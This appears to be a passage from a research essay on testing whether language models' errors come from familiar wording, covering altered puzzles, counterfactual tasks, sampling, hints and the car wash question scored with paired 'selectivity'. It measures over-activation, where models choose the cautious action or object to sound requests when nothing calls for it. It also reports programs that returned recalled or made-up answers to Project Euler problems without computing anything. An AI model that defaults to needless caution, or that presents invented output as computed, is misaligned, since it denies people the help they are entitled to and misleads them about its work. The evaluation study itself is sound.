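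Malek and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built the most useful example of this test. Their dataset, UNPUZZLES, pairs 97 well-known puzzles with versions that people edited slightly to make the answer obvious. The researchers then had o1 and a Gemini Flash model write controls for 64 altered puzzles whose answers are numbers or simple categories. Each control kept the altered puzzle's logic but changed the setting. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The answer is still "yes", because each Spurs fan can again be paired with an Arsenal fan.

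The results on those 64 puzzles for five of the nine models were:

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

The altered and reworded puzzles need the same reasoning, so the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on them is a better measure of how much familiar wording hurts than its 17-point drop from the original puzzles to the altered ones. The originals and altered puzzles also differ in difficulty. Gemini solved 66% of the reworded puzzles and 55% of the altered ones, a difference of 11 points, or seven puzzles out of 64. Familiar wording doesn't explain the 34% of reworded puzzles that Gemini still got wrong.

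The control matters even more for o3, which did slightly better on the altered puzzles than on the originals. That result doesn't rule out a bias, because the altered puzzles are meant to be trivial and a model should do much better on them than on the originals. Rewording the puzzles raised o3's score by another 5 points, or three puzzles, but it still got 20% wrong.

The 11-point gap may be too large because of how the puzzles were selected. The people who altered the puzzles were told to check that large models still gave the old answer, and to try again if they didn't. Controls, by contrast, were rejected if the model that wrote them couldn't solve them. Both rules widen the gap. All nine models did better on the reworded puzzles, by 5 to 19 points, but the selection could explain part of that consistency.

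Other evidence suggests that 11 points may understate the effect of typicality. Because the puzzle about football fans has the same structure as the chameleon puzzle, a model could recognise the original and reuse its solution. The test would then count a typicality error among the 34 points left over. Most of Gemini's wrong solutions to the full set contained borrowed material, yet rewording removed only about a quarter of its errors on the smaller set, which suggests that the reworded puzzles still resembled the originals.

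Some of the 34 points may not be errors by the model. On the full set, Gemini missed only six of the 97 original puzzles, so it should have missed at most six of these 64, but its 72% score means it missed 18. The researchers must have collected new answers or changed the marking. People marked the answers to the full set, while the smaller set contained only puzzles whose answers a program could check, and a strict program may have rejected some correct answers. The paper's text is even less reliable. It gives the drop from original to altered puzzles as 9.1 points for o3 and 54 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the scores in its table give 13.4 and 61.9.

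Anyone testing a single wrong answer this way can avoid most of these problems by writing two or three rewordings, solving them by hand before giving them to the model, and keeping all of them however it answers.

### 3. Vary familiarity while holding difficulty fixed

A control gives one comparison. A series of equally hard tasks that differ in how common they are can give clearer evidence, as the shift ciphers did.

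Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did much to establish this approach. They built 11 "counterfactual" tasks that each changed a rule people normally take for granted. Python numbers list positions from zero, for example, so they invented a version that starts from one. They also swapped the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game, retuned a guitar and set addition problems in bases other than 10.

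In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and 46 means four nines and six. Adding the last digits of 46 and 35 gives eleven, which is one nine and two, so the sum ends in 2 with 1 to carry. The first digit is then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 82. A model that ignores the instruction and adds in base ten will answer 81. That answer suggests bias, while a scatter of other wrong answers suggests trouble with the arithmetic.

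GPT-4 and the three other models in the study did consistently worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. They added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Similarly, among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best on a popular one.

A model might also fail because it doesn't understand the changed rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues added an easier question about each rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly, so misunderstanding explains few of its errors. When told to write code that draws objects upside down or rotated, it passed the check but still drew a house and a penguin upright, which are typicality errors. It also struggled to draw a recognisable cake or unicorn under the same instructions, which suggests that the task was close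 to the limit of its ability.

It is hard to make a task less familiar without also making it more difficult. Base 11 needs an extra symbol for ten, and recalling a tune in a new key may take two steps, remembering it in the usual key and then shifting the notes. Malek and colleagues changed only the names of the variables in logic formulas, which doesn't change the logic. On the most complex formulas, o1 chose the correct negation 75% of the time when the variables were single letters, 80% when they were words about films and 62% when they were random strings of 20 characters. The margins of error are 13 to 16 points, so the differences may be due to chance. Long random strings are also harder to copy, so they add difficulty even though the logic is the same.

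The reverse experiment keeps familiarity fixed and makes the task longer. Malek and colleagues generated random logic formulas, which have no famous original, and asked which of four assignments of true and false would make each one true. In one set of tests, o1's accuracy was 100% on formulas up to four layers deep, 73% at eight layers and 35% at 12, where guessing would give 25%. One would expect a steady fall like this if small errors add up, since even a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. When accuracy depends on the amount of work and the wrong answers follow no familiar pattern, a capability limit is the better explanation.

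*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports a more extreme case. The best of its five models solved all 80 programming problems in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, no model solved more than 11% of the same problems, and all the solved problems came from the easiest quarter. One of the languages, Whitespace, consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and another reads like the script of a play. The models had full documentation, and adding three solved examples raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average.

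Rarity only partly explains the low scores, because the inventors of these languages also made them difficult on purpose. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Befunge-98 programs run across a two-dimensional grid. Befunge-98 is the rarer of the two, with 86 tagged projects on GitHub compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck, yet the best score was higher in Befunge-98 (11.2%) than in Brainfuck (6.2%).

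### 4. Sample many times

If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a probability $p = 0.1$ of answering correctly on each attempt, ten attempts will include at least one right answer about 65% of the time. Ten failures in a row are therefore weak evidence of inability. At the 95% level, they are compatible with any $p$ up to about 0.26. Lowering that limit to 0.03 takes about 100 straight failures. The attempts must use sampling, because greedy decoding would repeat much the same reply.

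An occasional right answer among many familiar wrong ones is evidence of bias rather than a lack of ability, particularly if sound reasoning leads to it. But a model can also be right by luck: ten coin flips will almost certainly include the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and ten random guesses among four options will include it 94% of the time. It is therefore useful to compare the model's success rate with its rate on the competence control. If a model solves the control nine times in ten and the familiar-looking version once in 50, it has the ability and a strong bias. If it solves neither, more sampling is unlikely to help.

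Yan and colleagues gave each model five attempts at their Chinese problems. The share of problems that models solved at least once also fell sharply on the altered versions. They took this as a sign that the habit would be hard to train away, since reinforcement learning needs some right answers to reward. But a strong enough prior can make a right answer too rare to appear in five attempts, so the result doesn't show that the models lacked the ability. Sharma and Chopra drew eight samples per problem for the obscure programming languages and also found little improvement. The evidence for a real lack of ability is stronger there, since the solved examples hadn't helped either.

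The model can also reason before each attempt. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examines factual questions that two Llama 3.1 models had answered wrongly. When the models could reason first, at least one of 16 attempts was right for 59% of the smaller model's failures and 47% of the larger one's. Some of those successes must be lucky guesses, but the models probably already contained many of the facts.

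### 5. Give a hint without giving the answer

For the altered cowboy riddle, "Check which day he leaves" is a good hint because it points to the changed word and leaves the model to work out the rest. "The horse isn't named Friday" gives too much away. If a good hint leads to the right answer, the model had the ability. If the model repeats the changed detail correctly but still doesn't solve the problem, a lack of ability becomes more likely, as with o4-mini and the five-legged animals.

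*On the Tip of the Tongue* gave models the first token of the answer as a hint. This corrected about 60% of the failures that reasoning could also correct, but only 27–34% of the others. Models still often completed the answers in this second group, perhaps by guessing, although there was no other sign that they knew the facts. The difference between the two groups is therefore better evidence of hidden knowledge than the 60% alone.

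Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of their open-ended puzzle variants to narrow the range of possible answers, for example by offering three choices. This can help a model that has misread the question, but guessing among three choices also gives the right answer a third of the time.

Adding any text might change a model's answer, regardless of what the text says. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested this in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, using questions that depend on an unstated requirement. The best-known question is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models answer "walk", although the car has to be there. The researchers compared a version that stated the requirement with one that had a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place.

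| Model | Original question | Neutral sentence added | Requirement stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.2% | 63.2% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.2% | 72.3% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7% | 88.9% | 91.0% |

Li and colleagues compare accuracy with the hint to accuracy with the neutral sentence, and for Llama 4 the difference is 29 points. But the neutral sentence lowered the accuracy of all 14 models they tested. Compared with the original question, the hint raised Llama 4's accuracy by only about 13 points, and the rest of the 29 comes from the drop caused by the neutral sentence. It therefore makes sense to compare a hint with both the neutral sentence and the original question. In a separate test on six models, accuracy rose steadily as the hints got stronger, while irrelevant additions changed it by no more than 4 points.

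The hint also must not push the model toward one answer regardless of the facts. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for 11 of 14 models when the unstated requirement was removed, so some of their right answers probably came from defaulting to the cautious answer.

Worked examples are a stronger kind of hint. Yan and colleagues found that showing nine leading models the original problem and its solution raised their average score on altered problems by 5 points out of 100. Adding the instruction to take the wording literally brought the gain to 12.5 points. For exercises with no solution, they combined the instruction with an example of another unsolvable exercise. GPT-4.5's score rose from 13 to 58, but DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 3 to 11. GPT-4.5's large gain is hard to interpret because the example also shows that "there is no solution" is an acceptable answer, and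 the model could have copied it. Researchers could check for this by using the same prompt with solvable exercises.

### 6. Estimate exposure

If familiarity causes the errors, the model should fail more often on altered versions of problems it saw often than on altered versions of problems it seldom saw, even when the reworded controls are equally easy. If the errors are unrelated to exposure, typicality bias is a less likely explanation. When the training data are public, researchers can search them for the familiar original, as others did for Java bugs. A search for exact text will miss paraphrases and translations, so finding nothing doesn't prove that the model never saw the problem.

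For closed models, researchers need substitutes, such as the riddle-completion test that Fascendini and colleagues used. But a model may have memorized the answer without being able to reproduce the riddle's text, so a failed completion doesn't rule out exposure to the riddle.

The amount of online discussion is a rougher guide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) tested three inexpensive models on 992 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming exercises. Their programs returned 6,981 answers, of which 900 were right. Some programs calculated nothing and returned a fixed number, which the models recalled for early problems, which are widely discussed online, and made up for later ones. A right answer to a famous exercise can therefore be poor evidence of ability, but reading the program will show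 whether it computes anything. The early exercises also tend to be easier, so a higher score on them doesn't by itself prove recall.

### Do models recite or reason?

Researchers disagree about what the failures on altered problems imply. Yan and colleagues conclude that leading models recite solutions instead of reasoning when a problem looks like a classic one. Malek and colleagues write that their results suggest that models "mimic training data rather than performing true reasoning". Fascendini and colleagues say more cautiously that success on genuine riddles may reflect memory.

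Others think the models have the relevant knowledge but the question doesn't trigger it. *BrainBench* (2026) takes this view of questions like the car wash one, on which models averaged 40%. A model that can explain what happens at a car wash evidently knows that the car must be there.

Li and colleagues looked for that knowledge inside two open models. A simple classifier, using only a model's internal state, told questions with the requirement from rewritten ones without it 94.5% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. They then took the internal state produced by a question that stated the requirement and copied it into the model while it processed the original question. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 590 in Qwen3-14B but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

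The experiment supports the second view less firmly than the paper's title suggests. The two sets of questions differ in wording, so the classifier may have detected that difference rather than whether the model understood the requirement. The copied state came from a question that stated the requirement. Copying it worked in Qwen3-14B, which shows that the model can use the requirement once it is given, but not that the model had already worked it out.

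Rewording removed 11 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45 points of error, though it should rarely help a model that can only recite. The best combination of hints for Yan and colleagues' problems left most of the gap in place, though a modest hint should fix nearly everything if a model merely needs a reminder. Wu and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model can both reason and recite. Models that did better on ordinary tasks generally did better on the altered ones too, which suggests some general skill. But as the numbers in addition problems grew longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base ten than in other bases, which suggests that it had memorised part of what it knew about base ten.

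AI has now produced proofs that nobody had written before, which rules out the strongest claim, that language models can only recite. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely a computer can approximate the best solutions to hard optimisation tasks. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

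These proofs don't show how a model arrived at a particular answer to a riddle. A model that can reason may still repeat a memorized answer when a question looks familiar, just as a mathematician may answer an old riddle from memory without listening to the end. But the proofs do make it less plausible that a current leading model fails a trivial puzzle because it lacks the ability. The puzzle studies mostly used older models, some of which may have lacked skills that the newest ones have.

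### A skill tied to one familiar form

Suppose a model adds perfectly in base 10, but no rewording, hint or number of attempts gets it to add directly in base 9. When asked for 46 + 35 in base 9, it always gives the familiar base-10 answer, 81. The model may be able to add only in base 10, with no general skill of addition for a typicality bias to override, even though the mistake looks like a typicality error.

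One more prompt can help classify the failure. It asks the model to convert the numbers to base ten, where they are 42 and 32, add them to get 74, and convert that back to eight nines and two, or 82. If the model gets the right answer this way, the failure isn't a capability limit, since a reasonable prompt was enough to produce it. But a reminder that the problem was in base 9 wouldn't have been enough, because the model needed the problem translated into base ten, which it could already handle.

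Translation won't help if the model lacks the ability to translate. Sharma and Chopra tried a similar approach with the obscure programming languages by having one model plan each solution in ordinary pseudocode and another turn the plan into the target language. With up to five rounds of correction, GPT-5.4 solved 5.0% of the problems in Brainfuck, 8.8% in Befunge-98 and none in Whitespace. It could solve the same problems in Python, so the difficulty was in writing the algorithms in the new language rather than in finding them. A tool that converts one language into another would help more with that than another prompt.

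## Testing whether a right answer depends on the facts or on a default

A right answer can also mislead, because the model may give that answer to every question of the kind instead of using the fact that decides this one. The best evidence on how to distinguish the two cases comes from the car wash question mentioned in the last section.

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four leading chatbots whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Opper, a company that gives developers access to many AI models, soon put the question to 53 of them. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reports that 42 answered "walk" on the first try. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 were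 never right.

Another company, Rapidata, gave the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive, far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. The participants had two buttons and little reason to stop and think, so the figure probably reflects their quick answers more than what they can work out.

Sonar, from the search company Perplexity, shouldn't have been on the list of successes. It answered "drive" on the first try because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It never mentioned that the car needed to be at the car wash. In the ten later runs, Sonar gave the same argument but concluded "walk" every time.

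Results also depend on settings. The blogger chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II* (May 2026), tried a similar question in ordinary chat apps. Four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word with thinking mode off, but all except GPT-5.4 answered correctly with it on. Each result came from a single run, which can be a fluke, as Sonar's record shows.

"Walk" may be a typicality error. *The Car Wash Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that text about short distances is mostly about health, the environment and walkable cities, and seldom about taking an object somewhere for a service. If so, the familiar version of the question is about an ordinary errand close to home, for which "walk" is good advice. This account of the training data is a plausible guess rather than a measurement.

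### Two reasons to answer "drive"

*The Model Says Walk* (March 2026, with a major revision since) examines models that correctly answer "drive" to the car wash question. Some may do so because the car has to be at the car wash. Others may lean toward the more cautious action whenever a question looks as if it might have a catch. Asking more questions with a hidden requirement won't distinguish the two, because the cautious action is right every time.

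A minimal pair, two questions that differ in one detail, can show whether a right answer depends on the facts or on a default. For example, someone has bought a couch from a shop five minutes away and asks whether to walk or drive to collect it. Changing "couch" to "cushion" keeps the distance and the options the same but removes the reason to drive. A model that answers "drive" both times did not base its answer about the couch on the couch's size.

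The paper's main test, CORE-100, has 100 pairs built on this principle. The researchers put them to ten models in July 2026, seven times each. Let $p_A$ be the rate at which a model chooses the cautious action when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ the rate at which it chooses the same action when the requirement has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always drives has $p_A = p_R = 1$, so its selectivity is zero even though it gets every original question right. A model that always walks also scores zero, and so does one that flips a coin. To score 1, a model must choose the cautious action whenever it is needed and never otherwise.

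A model can lose selectivity through under-activation, which means missing a requirement that applies, or through over-activation, which means acting on a requirement that doesn't. Rearranging the definition shows how much each contributes:

$$1 - S = (1 - p_A) + p_R$$

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action every time it was needed ($p_A = 1.00$) and 18% of the time when it wasn't ($p_R = 0.18$), so its selectivity, $p_A - p_R$, was 0.82. Its entire shortfall from a perfect score of 1 was over-activation. GPT-5.4 had a $p_A$ of 0.92 and a $p_R$ of 0.31, for a selectivity of 0.61. Only 0.08 of its 0.39 shortfall came from overlooking a requirement. The people who rated the pairs had a $p_A$ of 0.97 and a $p_R$ of 0.10, for a selectivity of 0.87.

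It can help to picture a model that lets the fact decide in a share $f$ of cases and otherwise falls back on a default, choosing the cautious action with probability $g$. Then

$$p_A = f + (1-f)g, \qquad p_R = (1-f)g$$

Subtracting gives $S = f$, so under this simple assumption selectivity is the share of cases in which the fact decides. The default is $g = p_R/(1-S)$. When the fact doesn't decide, Claude would give the cautious answer 100% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 78% of the time. Real defaults surely vary from question to question, and these figures are only averages.

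### How the ranking changes

| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Rank by $p_A$ | Rank by selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2 (tied) | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 2 (tied) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 6 | 6 |
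| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 10 | 10 |
| Human raters | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the original questions, with a perfect score, but fourth on the pairs. DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 drops below two models that it beat on the originals.

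Claude Opus 4.6 trails the leader by 0.06, which is a small gap for a test of 100 pairs, so their order could easily change with different questions. The gap of 0.21 between Claude and GPT-5.4 is much harder to explain by chance.

Under-activation, the failure that made the car wash question famous, was the less common one in this test. It averaged about 6% across the ten models, while over-activation averaged about 22%.

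Over-activation often does less harm, though. Someone who drives to collect a cushion still gets the cushion, but someone who walks to collect a couch will struggle to bring it home. A cautious default can therefore be reasonable when a model is unsure. A user might consider over-activation the less serious failure, but selectivity counts the two equally because it is meant to measure whether the fact affected the answer, not how much harm the answer does.

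High selectivity doesn't prove careful reasoning either, since a model could answer "walk" for the cushion just because it associates cushions with carrying. But the test does show that the choice changed with the fact and not merely because the text was different. To check this, the researchers added a clause that left the requirement unstated, which changed average accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points for any model. A matched clause that stated the requirement raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 92% to 97% and Llama 4 Scout's from 80% to 97%.

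Larger tests that don't pair flawed tasks with sound ones can't separate models that notice the flaw from models that object out of caution. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 tasks that cannot work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounds the flaw with numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the flaw and declined to go ahead in 54.8% of the tasks. GLM-5.1 recognised the flaw but went along with the request in 44%, so a model that recognises a problem evidently doesn't always act on it. Because every task had a flaw, a model that looks for one in every request would do well even if it also objected to sound requests. The researchers also favoured tasks that another model had already failed, so the scores don't show how often such errors happen in everyday use.

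### When the fact moves the answer but doesn't decide it

A choice between two options hides how close the decision was. In another experiment, the researchers behind *The Model Says Walk* calculated a score for seven open models:

$$s = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive})$$

A positive score favours walking. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop. The right answer for the coffee shop depends on the distance, but for the car wash it is always "drive", so the car wash score should stay below zero at every distance.

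None of the models treated the distance as irrelevant to the car wash. Their preference for walking faded as the distance grew, in much the same way as it did for coffee. The two curves had a correlation of at least 0.80 in every model, and the same was true when the trip was to buy petrol or replace a tyre. The need to bring the car mostly moved the whole curve toward driving:

$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

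Here $d$ is the distance and $\delta$ is a negative number that differs between models. Three of the models show what follows from this:

| Model | Coffee shop, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average shift | Right answers at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 0 of 6 wordings |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 0 of 6 wordings |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 6 of 6 wordings |

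Changing the errand from coffee to the car wash shifted Qwen3-4B towards driving about four times as much as it shifted GPT-OSS-120B. But Qwen3-4B started with such a strong preference for walking that it still favoured the wrong answer by about 360,000 to one at 10 metres. GPT-OSS-120B favoured walking by only 2.5 to one even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it favour driving to the car wash by about eight to one. It was the only one of the seven models to answer the 100-metre question correctly, because its preference for walking was weak and not because the car wash had an unusually strong effect on it.

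This matches the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule used earlier for the ciphers. The requirement adds only limited evidence, and a short distance can outweigh it.

The shift is only roughly constant. For Qwen3-8B it was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 over all distances. A high correlation also doesn't measure the size of the shift. In similar tests that varied the price of a service or the distance a heavy purchase had to be carried home, the curves for the two conditions again rose and fell together, but the shift was usually large enough to produce the right choice. Five of six models chose correctly at every price, and four of six at every distance.

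The scores also leave out any reasoning the model might have written before answering, because the researchers added the word "Final:" and read off the probabilities of the two answers immediately. GPT-OSS-20B gave walking to the coffee shop the higher probability even when the shop was 100 kilometres away, but it seems unlikely to choose walking in a full reply.

The March version of the paper emphasized a different result. The researchers replaced each phrase in the question, compared the effects, and found that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. The revised version shows that this ratio depends heavily on the replacement. For GPT-OSS-120B, added in the revision, the ratio was 4.5 when they replaced each phrase with a blank and 0.5 when they used a vaguer phrase. The paper now treats these ratios only as a rough ranking, and the distance curves are better evidence.

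### Requirements that models miss most

Most of this evidence is about errands with a car. The researchers had earlier built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to see whether the problem is wider. Its 500 prompts cover travel, shopping, work and other everyday matters, and pair a tempting feature, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated requirement. The researchers gave each prompt to 14 models ten times.

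On the 142 basic questions in which a requirement applied, the models averaged 84.2%. Accuracy depended on the type of requirement:

| Unstated requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or opening time matters | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| The place must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
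| The method must be capable of the task | A sofa is too heavy to carry | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | A car with a flat tyre can't be driven | 93.3% |

On questions about a missing object, Llama 4 Scout was right 29.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.1%. Models answered 69.3% of the 142 questions correctly all ten times, which is lower than their overall average accuracy because they got some questions right only some of the time.

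On 19 scenarios that the researchers wrote in three strengths, accuracy rose as the cue toward the wrong answer weakened, from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. The weak version of the car wash question puts the car wash two miles away, where many people would drive for any errand, so a model can be right without taking the car into account. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models became better at identifying the requirement.

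Results on CORE-100 confirm that models have the most trouble when an object must be present. They chose the cautious action 73% of the time in these cases and at least 92% of the time for every other type of requirement. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 was right in 47% of its replies when an object had to be present and in all its replies for the other types, so all its under-activation came from this group. Over-activation was between 19% and 28% for every type.

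HOB is much less reliable as a test of over-activation. As the last section described, accuracy fell for 11 of the 14 models when the requirement was removed, but the rewrites that removed it often changed much else too. In one pair, the original is about washing a car before a road trip, and the rewrite is about collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday. On average, the two versions in a pair differed in length by ten words.

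The grader can cause errors too. The researchers had GPT-5.4 mark 480 CORE-100 replies whose choices a simple program had already identified. When GPT-5.4 saw only the question, the right answer and the reply, it agreed with the program every time. When it also saw a description of the original requirement, it wrongly rejected 95 of 96 correct replies to questions from which the requirement had been removed. A model used as a grader should get a separate description for each version of a question. Prompts meant to reduce the error should also be tested on both versions, since they can simply make a model more cautious.

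### How good are the 100 pairs?

The researchers considered 141 candidates to get their 100 pairs. The two versions in each pair could differ in length by at most two words, and the edit could not change the goal or the options. Only 4% of the HOB pairs would have met the paper's limits on length and similarity of wording.

Five people rated each version, and nobody rated both versions of a question in the same round. At least four of the five had to prefer the cautious action in the original and the other action after the edit. Two other people then compared the versions side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. This removed some poor questions, including one that relied on the false claim that household bleach is unsuitable for a swimming pool and one that relied on post-office rules for passport appointments, which aren't common knowledge.

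The human score of 0.87 comes from the same ratings used to choose the questions, so it is too high. Pairs on which people disagreed were left out, so human selectivity was at least 0.6 on every pair in the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro's slightly higher score of 0.88 therefore doesn't show whether it does better or worse than people in general. A fair comparison would need new raters who had no part in choosing the questions. The pool of 22 people was also small, and some of them saw revised versions of questions they had rated in an earlier round.

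Raters found the edited versions less natural than the originals, giving them averages of 3.3 to 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 4.0 to 4.2. So some over-activation could come from a model treating an odd question as a mistake and answering the more usual one, as with the altered riddles. But the human raters, given the same wording, chose the unneeded cautious action only 10% of the time.

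The models had to pick one of two options, which makes marking easy but rules out a reply such as "Walk, unless you need to bring the car." The wording of the options can also hint at the answer. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll that offered the choices "walk" and "take my car", all six models answered correctly, including GPT-5.4. Mentioning the car in one of the options may have been enough to prompt the right answer.

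The question's fame is harder to control for. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the research scientist Marina Danilevsky says that the question no longer works because "It's been learned." Chorrocks also concedes that Claude models may pass because they have been exposed to it. Exposure can't easily explain the earliest successes, because Claude Opus 4.6 was right ten times out of ten in results that Opper published only four days after the Mastodon post. Not every model has learned the question either, since GPT-5.5 still recommended walking in another Opper poll.

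The models in CORE-100 answered the car wash question in July, five months after it spread, and some may have learned that "drive" is the answer to questions like it. Paired scoring partly corrects for this. A model that has memorised "drive" will get the original right but will also tend to answer "drive" after the edit, so its selectivity will be low. The car wash question has in effect become a familiar original, so its altered version now tests for the opposite mistake, answering "drive" when the facts no longer support it.

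Anyone can check a right answer the same way, by changing the deciding fact and asking again in a fresh conversation. A few replies can reveal a fixed default but can't measure selectivity precisely. If a model chooses the cautious action in nine of ten replies to the original and three of ten to the edited version, its selectivity is 0.6, with a margin of error of about 0.34. More replies to the same pair narrow that margin, but testing whether the model uses such facts in general requires new pairs.

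## Reducing the error and checking that the fix worked

A prompt that gets a model to drive to the car wash may also get it to drive across the road for a cushion. Any fix for a typicality error can fail like this, by replacing one default with another, so it needs testing on ordinary requests as well as on the ones that went wrong. The fix also has to suit the cause:

| Likely cause | What to try first | What can go wrong |
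|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task but gives the familiar answer | Point to the unusual detail, or have the model reason before answering | The model starts treating every request as unusual |
| The model lacks a fact | Supply it, for example in a library's documentation | The model keeps to its old habit anyway |
| The model can't do the task | Use a stronger model or a tool | A lucky answer looks like success |
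| The request has two readings | Rewrite the request | The new wording gives away the answer |
| Many answers are valid and the model repeats one | Ask for several answers at once | Answers get worse further down the list |

### Prompts that put reasoning before the answer

One of the most successful prompts for the car wash question uses the STAR method, which tells the model to set out the situation, the task, the action that would achieve it and the result. Naming the task before the action should remind the model that the car has to be at the car wash. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly in none of 20 attempts without instructions and in 17 of 20 with a ten-line prompt built around STAR. With the same prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct in all 100 attempts.

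Jo then tried STAR inside the 60-line prompt of InterviewMate, a job interview coaching product. Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts with one user's profile and 6 of 20 with another's. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to give its answer before the reasoning that could correct it. In one reply from a separate trial, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four STAR steps, identified that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving.

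The main experiment supports this explanation less well than that one reply does. If the model had answered hastily and then reasoned correctly, its replies would have mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash. None of the 20 replies with the first profile did, and only two of the six right answers with the second profile did. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30–60 words, and either instruction could have caused the errors. Deleting just the line about specifics would have been a better test. Jo also didn't try Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the 100 right answers don't show how much the prompt contributed.

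Results on arithmetic give some independent support for changing how a model starts its reply. The model described in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) usually worked straight through questions such as 6 + 3 in base 7, where the answer is 12, without checking its steps. Starting the reply with a word such as "Okay", which tends to make the model go back over earlier steps, improved performance by up to 60%.

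### The same kind of prompt under paired scoring

Every one of Jo's trials used a question whose right answer is "drive", so a prompt that made the model always drive would have scored 100% too. *The Model Says Walk* avoids this problem by testing prompts on both versions of its 100 pairs. One prompt told the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions the goal depends on, and a third to break the goal into steps or resources. The table gives the change in selectivity, which measures how far a model's choice depends on the deciding fact:

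| Model | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |

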